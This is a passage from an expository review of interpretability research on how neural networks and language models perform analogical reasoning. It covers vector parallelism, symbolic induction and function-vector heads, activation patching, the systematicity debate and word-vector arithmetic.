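$$\cos(h'_t - h_s,\, h_f) = \frac{(h'_t - h_s)\cdot h_f}{\lVert h'_t - h_s\rVert\,\lVert h_f\rVert}$$

It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The prime on $h'_t$ marks the target's output vector, which the network uses to score that entity as an answer. The other two are input vectors.

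To compare the measures, suppose three blue entities are at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), f is (1, 0), and the input and output vectors are the same. After training, suppose the red counterparts are at (1, 0), (3, 0) and (1, 3). The steps from blue to red are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with squared lengths 1, 1 and 2. The energy is $2(1+1+2) = 8$. The cosines with f are 1, 1 and 0.71, which average 0.90. Adding f to each blue entity gives the first two counterparts exactly and misses the third by one unit.

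| Arrangement | Steps from blue to red | Energy | Average parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0, 3), (−3, 0), (0, −3) | 54 | −0.33 |
| After training | (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 8 | 0.90 |
| Close but not parallel | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| Parallel but far apart | (3, 0), (3, 0), (3, 0) | 54 | 1 |

The last two rows show that low energy and high parallelism can occur separately. Counterparts can be close together without sharing a common step, so adding f gives wrong answers even though the energy is low. They can also be far apart but separated by exactly the same step, so adding f works perfectly if f is long enough. Of the two measures, only parallelism is a direct test of the addition.

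In the trained networks, the energy falls well before the networks answer the withheld analogies correctly. The attention from f to the source entity also tends to rise early, while parallelism rises together with performance. This order fits the proposed account. But if a network uses separate vectors for input and output, it doesn't use the target's input vector to answer "sun, f", because the nucleus isn't in the input. The falling energy would then be a sign that the network has learned the shared structure, not a step in computing the answer.

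If this account is right, the holistic part of the reasoning happens during training, as each entity's position comes to reflect its relations with all the others. That would explain why removing atomic facts prevents analogy but leaves composition intact. To answer, the network would then copy once and add once. By contrast, a person who meets two unfamiliar systems, or a language model that first reads about them in a prompt, has to match their relations on the spot.

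### The same signs in Gemma 2

Minegishi and colleagues looked for similar signs in two of Google's Gemma 2 language models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. In their prompt, entity 1 has relation a to entity 2 and relation b to entity 3, while entity 6 has relation a to entity 4 and relation b to entity 7. Given that 6 is the counterpart of 1, the model has to supply the counterpart of 3, which is 7. The smaller model assigns this answer a probability of 0.74. The irregular numbering rules out a shortcut such as adding 3 to every number.

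Here Minegishi and colleagues tracked the activations across layers instead of training steps. In both models the energy falls in the later layers, and the probability of 7, measured with the logit lens, rises at about the same point. In the 2B model, corresponding entities are only weakly aligned at layer 7 but clearly aligned at layer 21. When the prompt contains more entities, the answer emerges at a later layer. Llama models behave in much the same way. On E-KAR, a set of 868 multiple-choice analogies in ordinary language, the energy in the 9B model also falls before the probability of the right option rises.

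The result depends heavily on the format of the prompt. Each number has a small marker around it, and without the markers the probability of 7 in the 2B model drops from 0.74 to 0.09. With the labels from the small-network experiments, it is 0.27, and 6 is more likely than 7. The model could also reach 7 by matching positions in the list of facts, because 3 is the last entity in its group and 7 is the last in the other. The longer prompts have the same order. Changing the order of the facts in one group would distinguish position matching from reasoning by analogy.

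### Does the alignment produce the answer?

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that real analogies seldom come with a token that signals the mapping, as f does in their task. When they removed f and gave the network three blue entities and two of their three red counterparts, it could still learn to supply the missing one, but less accurately. They also acknowledge that real analogies are rarely perfect. When they replaced some of the copied relation labels with random ones, accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels grew.

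Another limit is that the energy depends on the vectors' lengths. Doubling the length of every vector quadruples the energy without changing the arrangement. In the small networks, vectors can keep growing after accuracy has levelled off, so the energy rises slowly while performance stays the same.

The most serious limit is that the evidence is mostly correlational. The researchers observed the alignment and the answers changing together, and they list activation patching as future work. In a one-layer network, the experiment would be simple. A researcher could replace the information f copied from the sun with what it would have copied from the planet, and the network should then answer "electron". To test the alignment, the researcher could move the sun's vector slightly out of line in successful training runs and see whether only the sun's analogy fails.

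Minegishi and colleagues took the energy measure from Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025), who placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a grid and gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B a long sequence of words from a random walk between neighbours. As the sequence went on, the model's vectors for the words came to form a grid too. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at naming a valid next word, so the grid seemed to make this improvement possible.

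*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit is a set of attention heads that predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. In a random walk, any word that once followed "apple" must be its neighbour, so this copying rule always gives a valid step without needing a grid. Disabling these heads made the model much worse at the task. Park and colleagues had considered a cruder kind of copying and found that it didn't fit the way accuracy rose. They also reported that changing the activations along the grid's main directions affected the answers, so the model may partly rely on the grid.

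Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use such a grid for anything else. They divided the energy of neighbouring words by the total energy over all pairs of words, which cancels the effect of vector length. Three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 all formed the grid. The models could continue a walk, but did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word at the start of their reply, even though the grid was at least as clear in that case.

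In a second task, a few examples after the walk each paired a word with the one two steps below it, and the model had to apply this rule to a new word. This is close to an analogy, because the words matter only for their positions. The open models got about 40 per cent right on a grid of 16 words and did worse on most of the others. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, some exceeded 75 per cent, so the rule was not the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert when it is present but does not affect the answer. The alignment in Gemma 2 might be inert too, and neither the energy nor the logit lens can rule this out.

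### A theory of why similar things share properties

Xu and colleagues use proofs to address the causal question. They define an analogical argument as an inference that things sharing some properties also share another. In one example, the similarity premises are that a chair is used for resting and that a sofa is too. The attribution premise is that a sofa is furniture, and the conclusion is that a chair is also furniture. They count an inference as successful if the property transfers, whether or not the conclusion is true. In another example, they give a pika feathers and call it a bird, although pikas are small mammals.

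The network has one attention layer followed by one linear layer, and every input is two tokens long, such as "chair, used for". All the token vectors start out perpendicular to one another, so the vectors for "chair" and "sofa" are initially no more similar than any other pair. The proofs assume that the vectors have very many dimensions, the initial weights are small and the training steps are short. They also assume that the attention layer trains before the linear layer. The first five results hold with high probability under these conditions. The sixth concerns a different kind of network, a stack of linear layers without attention.

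| Theorem | What the network trains on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All premises together, with the similarity premises repeated often enough | At some point in training it gets every conclusion right |
| 2 | Both similarity premises, then attribution | The same |
| 3 | "Chair, resting" and "sofa, furniture", then "sofa, resting" | It fits every premise, but guesses the conclusions |
| 4 | Two-step chains with identity bridges (explained below), with the first steps and bridges repeated often enough | It gets every two-step conclusion right |
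| 5 | The same chains without bridges | It fits every step, but guesses the conclusions |
| 6 | Perpendicular inputs, few of which share a label, in layers that start by leaving their input unchanged and train one at a time | Inputs with the same label become at least as similar with each layer, apart from a small error |

Theorem 1 works as follows. "Chair, used for" and "sofa, used for" have the same correct answer, so early in training both push the network's weights in the same direction. The attention layer multiplies each token's vector by a matrix $V$. If $a$ is the chair and $a'$ the sofa, the shared push makes $Va$ and $Va'$ almost parallel:

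$$\cos(Va,\, Va') = 1 - o(1)$$

The term $o(1)$ shrinks towards zero as the vectors get wider. When the linear layer later learns to answer "furniture" for the sofa, it gives the same answer for the chair, because it receives nearly the same vector for both. Xu and colleagues call this feature resemblance. The number of repetitions the proof requires grows slowly with the number of entities. In practice the network needed no repetitions, so only the proof seems to need them.

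The order of training matters because the sofa's vector depends on what the network learns about the sofa first. In Theorem 3, the network first learns that a chair is for resting and that a sofa is furniture. Those answers differ, so the vectors for chair and sofa develop separately and end up almost perpendicular. The network then learns, as a separate fact, that a sofa is for resting.

The proof may overstate how inevitable the failure is, because it freezes the attention layer after the first phase, so the vectors couldn't align later even if training favoured it. Xu and colleagues therefore also trained a one-layer network in which every part could change throughout. The cosine between the vectors rose to 0.44, but this evidently wasn't enough, as the network still solved fewer than 1 per cent of the test questions when the missing similarity premise came last.

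Theorems 4 and 5 apply the idea to reasoning in two steps. Suppose a network learns that the Eiffel Tower is in the city of Paris and that Paris is in the country of France, and then has to name the Eiffel Tower's country. "Paris" is an answer in one fact and an input in the other, and nothing in training identifies the two as the same thing. An identity bridge is an extra training fact, such as "Paris, is, Paris", that makes this connection. With it, the Eiffel Tower and Paris share an answer, like the chair and the sofa, and the country transfers from Paris to the Eiffel Tower.

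*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by experiment. Patching showed that without the bridge, the middle entity did not link the two steps in unfamiliar combinations.

This need not conflict with the results of Minegishi and colleagues, whose networks learned composition before analogy and needed no bridges, because the setups differ. Those networks trained on many complete two-step facts, and each test question included both relations. In the theorems, the network is never trained on a two-step fact, and the question omits the first relation.

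### The theory in larger models

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of order on networks that don't meet most of the theory's assumptions. They trained a network with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on invented facts, and fine-tuned three pretrained models on sentences like those about the sofa. The figures are the share of conclusions that were correct, with the similarity of the paired entities' vectors in brackets.

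| Network | All together | Attribution last | Similarity last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 100% (0.92) | 100% (0.97) | 0% (0.00) |
| GPT-2 design | 100% (1.00) | 100% (0.80) | 0.7% (0.43) |
| Llama-3-1B | 73% (0.82) | 86% (0.80) | 53% (0.64) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% (0.85) | 72% (0.80) | 33% (0.75) |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% (0.38) | 75% (0.38) | 34% (0.27) |

Every network did worst when it learned the similarity last, as the theory predicts. The pretrained models still got between a third and a half of the conclusions right in this case. Their pretraining data presumably included the fact that chairs are furniture, so some of these correct answers may not depend on the premises.

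The similarity figures fit less well. Llama did better with attribution last than with everything together, although its vectors were slightly less similar. In Qwen-3-8B, the similarity of the full vectors hardly distinguished the three orders. Xu and colleagues then kept only the strongest 20 per cent of the feed-forward activations at the words that state the relation, and the three orders ranked as expected. They may be right that the full vectors contain much that is irrelevant to the task, but the evidence is weaker because they chose this measure after the first one failed.

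### Two definitions of analogy

The two studies examine different stages of analogy, as Gentner's theory describes it. Minegishi and colleagues' networks pair the sun with the nucleus, but the task doesn't require them to infer anything new about the nucleus from the pairing. Xu and colleagues' networks do transfer a new property from one item to another, but the two items already share a property that the training data states in the same words. In Gentner's terms, a chair and a sofa have a literal similarity, because they look alike and have the same use.

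Xu and colleagues say their definition also covers analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D" if each pair counts as one object. *Persuasion* and Jane Austen would then be one object and *1984* and Orwell another, and both would have the property that the second item wrote the first. This describes a finished analogy, but it doesn't help a solver who has *1984* and is looking for Orwell, because the second object doesn't exist until somebody supplies the answer.

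The proposed mechanisms differ as well. The f vector links the sun to the nucleus but keeps their representations distinct. Feature resemblance makes two things nearly interchangeable to the network, so whatever it learns about one tends to transfer to the other. A network that treated the nucleus like the sun would therefore predict that the nucleus is yellow. Neither study tests whether a network drops attributes such as color, as Gentner's theory requires, and neither includes higher-order relations.

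Both also label the relations in advance, using the same token for the same relation in each situation. The story problem has no label for what the mule's interest in the pears has in common with Cindy's interest in the records.

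## Interventions in language models: abstract rules

A language model can infer an unlabelled relation from two examples in its prompt. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models rows of three tokens in which the third repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB). Each prompt contains two complete rows that follow the same rule and an unfinished row for the model to complete. For example, after "iac ^ ilege ^ iac" and "ptest ^ yi ^ ptest", the model should complete "ks ^ ixe ^" with "ks".

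The tokens are random and no two rows share any, so a model can't rely on what it has learned about "iac" or "ks", only on the pattern of repeated tokens within each row. Psychologists had used such patterns, including in experiments with seven-month-old infants, to argue that people process abstract symbols. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, got 95 per cent of 2,000 of these prompts right.

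### One prompt in three stages

Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three stages, each with its own kind of attention head. Their account depends on the fact that a head can select a position using different information from what it copies. The head compares a *query* computed at the current position with a *key* at each earlier position, then copies a third vector, the *value*, from positions where the two match well.

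In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* operate at the third token of each complete row. At the second "iac", the head matches the token with the first "iac" but copies only the earlier token's place in the row, not its identity. The third position now holds something like "same as the first item", which Yang and colleagues treat as an abstract variable, A. The same happens at the second "ptest". If the rows had followed the ABB rule, the heads would have matched the third token with the second and written B.

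In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* operate at the final "^", where the model has to answer. They attend to the third item of each complete row, which is the variable A both times, and predict that A comes next. This step doesn't need the actual tokens.

In late layers, *retrieval heads* use A as a pointer, attending to the token with that role in the unfinished row and copying it, which gives "ks".

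The model can only do this if it has already attached A to "ks". Yang and colleagues assume this step rather than demonstrate it, relying on Feng and Steinhardt's finding that language models keep track of which things belong together by adding a shared vector tag to each.

### Changing the role or the token

Yang and colleagues found these heads by patching activations between pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differ in a token's role in one condition and in which token is the answer in the other.

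| What differs | Prompt that receives the patch | Prompt that supplies it | Expected answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe (answer: ks) | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks (answer: ks) | ixe |
| Token | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe (answer: ks) | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ixe ks (answer: ixe) | ixe |

In the role condition, both prompts have the answer "ks" and their complete rows end in the same tokens, but one prompt follows ABA and the other ABB. If a patch carries the role B into the ABA prompt, the model should apply ABB to "ks ixe" and answer "ixe", which isn't the right answer to either prompt. Patching a head that carried only tokens would not produce this answer. Yang and colleagues patched the third items of the complete rows to find symbol abstraction heads, and the final position to find symbolic induction heads.

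In the token condition, both prompts follow ABA, so a head that carries only the variable should have no effect. The final position was patched in this condition to find retrieval heads. This is a less demanding test because "ixe" is also the right answer to the prompt that supplies the activations, so any head that carries the finished answer would pass, however the model arrived at it.

They measured each effect with a causal mediation score, which uses logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. If one token's logit is higher than another's by $d$, that token is $e^d$ times as probable. Let $f(c)[y]$ be the logit of token $y$ on the prompt $c$, let $y$ be the right answer and $y^*$ the answer expected after the patch, and let $c^*$ be the patched run. The score is

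$$s = \big(f(c^*)[y^*] - f(c^*)[y]\big) - \big(f(c)[y^*] - f(c)[y]\big)$$

The following logits are invented.

| Invented logits | ks | ixe | ixe minus ks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 14.0 | 11.0 | −3.0 |
| After the patch | 13.2 | 11.4 | −1.8 |

The score is $-1.8 - (-3.0) = 1.2$. The patch made "ixe" more probable relative to "ks", but the model still answers "ks", which went from about 20 times as probable as "ixe" to about 6 times. So a positive score doesn't mean the answer changed. In Llama-3.1 70B, the highest scores for single heads were around 0.5 for symbol abstraction and around 1 for the other two kinds, which suggests that several heads share each job.

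Yang and colleagues counted only heads whose scores were too high to be due to chance after correcting for the number of heads tested. Relatively few passed. Those with the expected effects were in early, middle and late layers, as proposed.

I don't think this order is strong evidence by itself. The rule is visible only in the complete rows, and the model must give its answer at the final position. Any transformer that infers a rule from examples will therefore process the examples, move the result to the final position, and then select a token. The role condition is better evidence because its effects appear at positions where the two prompts have identical tokens.

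### Further evidence for the stages

The attention patterns largely fit the proposal. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first in ABA rows and to the second in ABB rows. This attention was sharper in the second example than in the first. At the final position, symbolic induction heads attended to the ends of the complete rows, and retrieval heads attended to the token the model was about to repeat.

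Yang and colleagues also trained a linear probe to tell ABA from ABB prompts, then tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. Its accuracy was 98.6 per cent on the symbol abstraction heads and 98.1 per cent on the symbolic induction heads, so these heads represent the rule in a form that carries over to new tokens.

In the ablation experiment, disabling heads from the highest score to the lowest soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Disabling random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, had the same effect only when almost all of the model's 5,120 heads were removed. This shows that the model needs the high-scoring heads for the task, but it may need them for following examples in general. Ablations on unrelated tasks would help to settle that.

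Yang and colleagues call the heads both necessary and sufficient, but by "sufficient" they mean that patching the heads has predictable effects, which is weaker than showing that the heads can do the task alone. They did not run the heads as a separate circuit, so they did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the three stages leave out.

Repeating the patching in twelve more models brought the total to 13, from four families. With ten examples in the prompt, the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models had nearly perfect accuracy, and all of them had heads of each kind. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and showed little sign of symbol abstraction heads, with a few for ABA and none for ABB.

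This fits the idea that the task depends on those heads, but GPT-2 is also older and smaller than the rest, so other differences could explain its failures. GPT-2 did have heads that scored highly as symbolic induction heads. If these can appear where the model has hardly any symbol abstraction heads to supply them with variables, a high score doesn't prove that a head works on variables. (GPT-2 might compute the variables in some other way, for instance by spreading the work too thinly for any one head to stand out.)

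### Induction heads and function vectors

Symbolic induction heads are named after ordinary induction heads, the copying heads that could more simply explain how Llama continues a random walk. If a text mentions "Anne Elliot" and later "Anne", an ordinary induction head raises the probability that "Elliot" comes next.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers, because the word "Elliot" and the later "Anne" have no information in common at first. A head in the earlier layer copies information about the first "Anne" into the position of the next word, "Elliot". That position then holds both its own word and a record that "Anne" came before it. At the later "Anne", the induction head finds the position with that record and copies its word, "Elliot". The mechanism works even for names that the model has never seen. This account comes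 from small models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it becomes more complex in larger ones.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads also perform more abstract operations than literal copying. If so, symbolic induction heads might just be ordinary induction heads. Literal copying doesn't solve the present task, because "ixe" hasn't occurred earlier in the prompt, so the model can't look up what followed it. But the same head might copy literally in one prompt and more abstractly in another. To test this, Yang and colleagues gave Llama a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time the sequence appeared. This measure had a correlation of only 0.11 with the symbolic induction scores, so mostly different heads seem to perform the two functions.

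Symbolic induction heads turned out to have much more in common with the heads behind function vectors, which *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced. A function vector is an activation vector that carries a task shown by examples. Suppose the task is to give opposites, with examples such as "hot: cold" and "up: down". The researchers first record the average output of every head over many such prompts. Then they shuffle the answers, so that the examples no longer show the task, and insert one head's average output into the shuffled prompt. If the right answer becomes more probable, that head carries information about the task. They add up the average outputs of the best heads, the set $\mathcal{A}$, to get the function vector for task $t$:

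$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Here $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$. Adding $v_t$ to the residual stream of an unrelated prompt can make a model perform the task without examples. Given only "tall:", the model might then continue with "short".

The scores for function-vector heads and symbolic induction heads had a correlation of 0.86, and Yang and colleagues conclude that they are essentially the same heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) also treats "symbolic induction heads" as another name for function-vector heads. The high correlation is less surprising given that Yang and colleagues computed both scores from ABA and ABB prompts at the final position, so both measured which heads there can move the model towards the answer that a rule requires.

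At the third item of the complete rows, function-vector scores correlated instead with symbol abstraction (0.47) and barely with symbolic induction (0.06). Yang and colleagues infer that the model forms a function vector for each example and then combines these vectors at the end.

Induction heads, which copy literally, and function-vector heads may not be entirely separate either. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that the two kinds are distinct but correlated, and Yang and colleagues cite its finding that function-vector heads often begin training as induction heads.

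The word "symbolic" may not add much to the idea of a function vector. In this task, A is always the first item of a row and B is always the second, so predicting the variable A amounts to following the instruction "repeat the first item", which a function vector could also encode.

Yang and colleagues partly addressed this with four-token patterns such as AABA and ABCB, where the same variable appears in more than one place. They tested what determines where the symbolic induction heads attend. The heads' queries and keys correlated more strongly with an item's place in its row (0.63 and 0.73) than with the preceding variable (0.33 and 0.29). So the heads seem to match items across rows by place, such as fourth with fourth, which works as long as all the rows have the same length. Place is still abstract because any token can occupy it, but it is a limited kind of symbol.

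### Letters and words

The ABA and ABB rules involve only sameness, so Yang and colleagues also tried the role and token conditions on two kinds of analogy. The letter strings use the ordinary alphabet, so the results don't cover the shuffled alphabets on which models did so poorly in the behavioural experiments. In a successor problem, [i j k] becomes [i j l]. In a predecessor problem, [j k l] becomes [i k l]. Llama-3.1 70B solved 99 per cent of the successor problems and 82 per cent of the predecessor problems.

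The verbal analogies use synonyms or opposites. After "impoverished : poor" and "courageous : brave", the model has to complete "lazy :" with "idle". After "rich : poor" and "fearful : brave", it has to complete "energetic :" with the same word. Yang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model ranked it above the word that fits the other relation, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Llama scored 77 per cent on synonyms and 88 per cent on opposites.

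Both tasks again showed effects in early, then middle, then late layers. To see whether the same heads were responsible, Yang and colleagues correlated all the heads' scores between relations and between tasks.

| Scores compared | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Successor and predecessor | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Opposite and synonym | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |
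| ABA/ABB task and letter strings | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbal analogies and letter strings | 0.08 | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| Verbal analogies and ABA/ABB task | 0.08 | 0.36 | −0.10 |

Only symbolic induction heads overlap noticeably between verbal analogies and the other tasks. If one set of heads handled every abstract rule, all of these figures should be high. It makes sense that the heads for symbol abstraction differ, since a model needs the meanings of "rich" and "poor" to relate them but can match "iac" with "iac" without using any meaning. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same high-level strategy across tasks, with some specialisation among the heads.

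The evidence supports a common order of steps across the tasks more than the single general mechanism that the heads' names suggest. In the ABA task, a retrieval head copies the answer from the prompt. It can't do that in the verbal task, because "idle" isn't in the prompt. At most it could fetch "lazy" or "energetic", and another component would have to turn that into "idle". Yang and colleagues found signs of such an extra step in the letter-string task, where the feed-forward blocks had most of their effect after the retrieval heads, as if the model first fetched "y" and then changed it to "z".

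The correlation of −0.63 is odd because it is between head scores for two relations within the same task. Specialised heads should give a correlation near zero, but a negative correlation means that heads with high scores for one relation tend to have low or negative scores for the other.

The design of the task may explain this. The two prompts share the answer "idle" but end in different words, and a patch in either direction is supposed to make "active" more probable. A head that carries the meaning of the last word, but not the relation, to the final position would make "active" more probable when patched from the "energetic" prompt and less probable when patched from the "lazy" prompt, so its two scores would have opposite signs. If many heads behave like this, some of the scores for symbolic induction in verbal analogies reflect the words and not the rule. The ABA task avoids this problem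 because both of its prompts end with the same two tokens in a different order.

### Are the symbols fully abstract?

A variable in algebra is the same whatever number it stands for. If the heads represented variables in this strict sense, their outputs for A would be alike whichever tokens were used. Yang and colleagues compared the outputs across prompts. For symbol abstraction heads, the similarities correlated at 0.56 with the pattern expected of pure variables and at 0.24 with the pattern expected of pure tokens. For symbolic induction heads, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.03, although Yang and colleagues also saw faint traces of token identity there.

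The probe's success shows that part of each output represents the rule independently of the tokens, but not that the later heads use only that part. If they also use the rest, the model's reasoning will depend somewhat on the specific tokens. In the first version of the study, Yang and colleagues thought it more likely that the model implements "an approximate version of these computations". The extended version leaves the question open and notes that people also reason better about some contents than others.

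One way to test this is to change the part that represents the rule and leave everything else alone. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, did so in small networks that they trained from scratch on ABA and ABB. (Webb also worked on the original study, so this isn't an independent check.) They averaged the activations at the third token over 1,000 prompts for each rule, with the same tokens in both sets, so that the difference between the two averages reflects only the rule. On a new ABA prompt they then replaced the activation $z$ at that position, in every layer, with

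$$z - \hat{e}_A + \hat{e}_B$$

where $\hat{e}_A$ and $\hat{e}_B$ are the averages for ABA and ABB. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the answer that the other rule requires. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, a transformer of GPT-2's design reached 100 per cent. So a network can use a representation of the rule that works for any tokens, though this doesn't establish that Llama does.

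The flip rate depended on the variety of the training data. It was close to zero with 200 training examples and 100 per cent with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the flip rate when the network first became accurate was 5 per cent with two rules and 95 per cent with ten. When each token appeared in only one role during training, networks could solve ordinary test prompts almost perfectly with a flip rate near zero, presumably by learning which tokens go with which role.

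Li and Webb reproduced only part of the three-stage account. Their transformer developed symbol abstraction heads in its first layer, but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, it used a rotation. It stored the two tokens of the unfinished row in separate parts of the residual stream and swapped them under one rule but not the other, so that the correct token ended up where the output stage would read it. Li and Webb suspect that more varied rules would produce the missing heads, but they haven't tested this. The result shows that networks can apply the same simple rule in at least two ways.

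Li and Webb also trained a plain network without attention, which reached a flip rate of 100 per cent too. They conclude that varied data matter more than the transformer's design. The comparison isn't quite equal, because this network has no separate stream for each token, so they had to change its entire hidden vector instead of one position. The result also shows that a high flip rate is weak evidence about the mechanism, since a network without attention can't contain symbol abstraction heads.

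Al-Saeedi and Harma (2025) provide independent support in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*. They found that even a two-layer model can learn and complete abstract templates, through a mechanism they call an abstraction head. Because their models were small, the results don't show whether the three stages describe Llama correctly.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

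Describing neural networks as containing symbols revives a dispute from the 1980s, when connectionists proposed such networks as a new theory of the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats. A mind that builds thoughts from reusable symbols, as sentences are built from words, would automatically have this property.

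McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, puts the challenge to neural networks as a dilemma. If networks can't explain why thought is systematic, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind. If they can, but only by implementing a system of structured symbols, they are not an alternative to the symbolic theory.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had repeatedly tried to build structured representations into networks, so structure couldn't be the main point of disagreement. This is a fair point about the theorists, but Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that such networks are just implementations.

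Llama's designers didn't build in variables or pointers. If Yang and colleagues are right, training produced them anyway, which seems to put the model on the second horn of the dilemma. Yang and colleagues conclude that some critics were wrong to claim that networks need built-in machinery for symbols, but that networks may be able to reason abstractly only by developing such machinery.

However, the second horn assumes that the implementation is exact. We can explain a pocket calculator's answers by the rules of arithmetic and ignore its circuits, because the circuits implement those rules exactly. If a network follows symbolic rules only approximately, the rules will explain most of its answers, but explaining some of its errors will require describing the network itself. Results from Llama hint at this. The outputs of its symbolic induction heads matched the pattern for pure variables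 less well when the model answered wrongly (0.49) than when it answered correctly (0.63).

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how good such an approximation can be. They start from the problem that adding up the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" gives the same total in any order. A tensor product representation avoids this by combining each item, or filler, with a vector for its role before adding. If $f_i$ is a filler and $r_i$ its role, the whole structure becomes

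$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. $W$ then stretches the result, and $b$ shifts it. In the simplest case, with A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, the pair CA becomes (3, 1) and AC becomes (1, 3), which preserves the order.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the activations of trained networks, then replaced the activations with the equation's output. This hardly changed the behaviour of small networks of three designs or of seven language models. They used the answers only afterwards, as a test, so the fitting procedure is less likely to have learned the task itself.

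They could also edit the structure. After giving a language model the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective role to the object's, and the model behaved as if it had been given "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The equation even worked for words in roles that were missing from the data they had fitted it to. This looks much like the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded.

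The fit is close but not perfect, so it doesn't show that these models merely implement a symbolic system. Yang and colleagues did not test whether removing the traces of token identity would change any of Llama's answers.

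## Interventions in language models: word relations and stories

A relation such as "author of" depends on what the words mean, unlike the ABA and ABB rules. Nothing in the names *Persuasion* and Jane Austen shows that she wrote it. An old idea is that a network represents such a relation as a fixed step from one word's vector to another's.

### King minus man plus woman

In 1973 the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that people solve four-term analogies by completing a parallelogram between points in a mental space. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues made the idea famous in 2013, using word vectors that a small network had learned from text. In a toy version with two numbers per word, let man be (1, 1), woman (1, 3) and king (5, 1). Then

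$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} = (5, 1) - (1, 1) + (1, 3) = (5, 3)$$

and if queen is at (5, 3), the arithmetic has solved the analogy.

Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, and the result never exactly matches a word's vector, so the method picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. Suppose woman is at (1, 2) and queen at (4, 3). The sum is now (5, 2), which has a cosine of 0.97 with queen but 0.98 with king, so the method picks "king". With real vectors, Linzen (2016) found in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* that the nearest word was the third term of the analogy (here, king) in 93 per cent of cases and the second term in another 5 per cent.

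Most studies avoid this by excluding the three given words as answers. With that restriction, the method answered about 60 per cent of a standard test set correctly in Linzen's experiments. Choosing the nearest neighbour of the third word, without using the first pair, got about 24 per cent. For plurals, this shortcut reached 70 per cent because the nearest word to a singular noun is often its plural. Even moving in the wrong direction along the offset got 45 per cent for plurals. Accuracy on American cities and their states fell from 69 to 17 per cent when Linzen reversed the problems, although the offset was the same. So the offsets carry some information about relations, but less than the overall accuracy suggests.

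Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, had already shown that the method amounts to comparing single words. If all vectors have length 1, it chooses the word $x$ that maximises

$$\cos(x, \text{king}) - \cos(x, \text{man}) + \cos(x, \text{woman})$$

The arithmetic "king" − "man" + "woman" can return "queen" because "queen" resembles "king" and "woman" more than it resembles "man", even if the step from "man" to "woman" differs from the step from "king" to "queen". *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) concludes that the steps within the tested pairs are not similar enough to support the arithmetic.

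The parallelogram might still describe which answers people like. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had six language models complete 846 analogies that people had completed in an earlier study. They then recruited 390 people to rate many of the completions. Completions that fitted the parallelogram better in GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from which words occur together, tended to get higher ratings. The correlation was only 0.19, so the fit accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in the ratings. When Liu and colleagues measured the same fit in the residual streams of four of the models, it predicted the ratings even less well. The models therefore produced answers that fit the parallelogram, but there was little evidence that they used it to do so.

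### Which words the answer depends on

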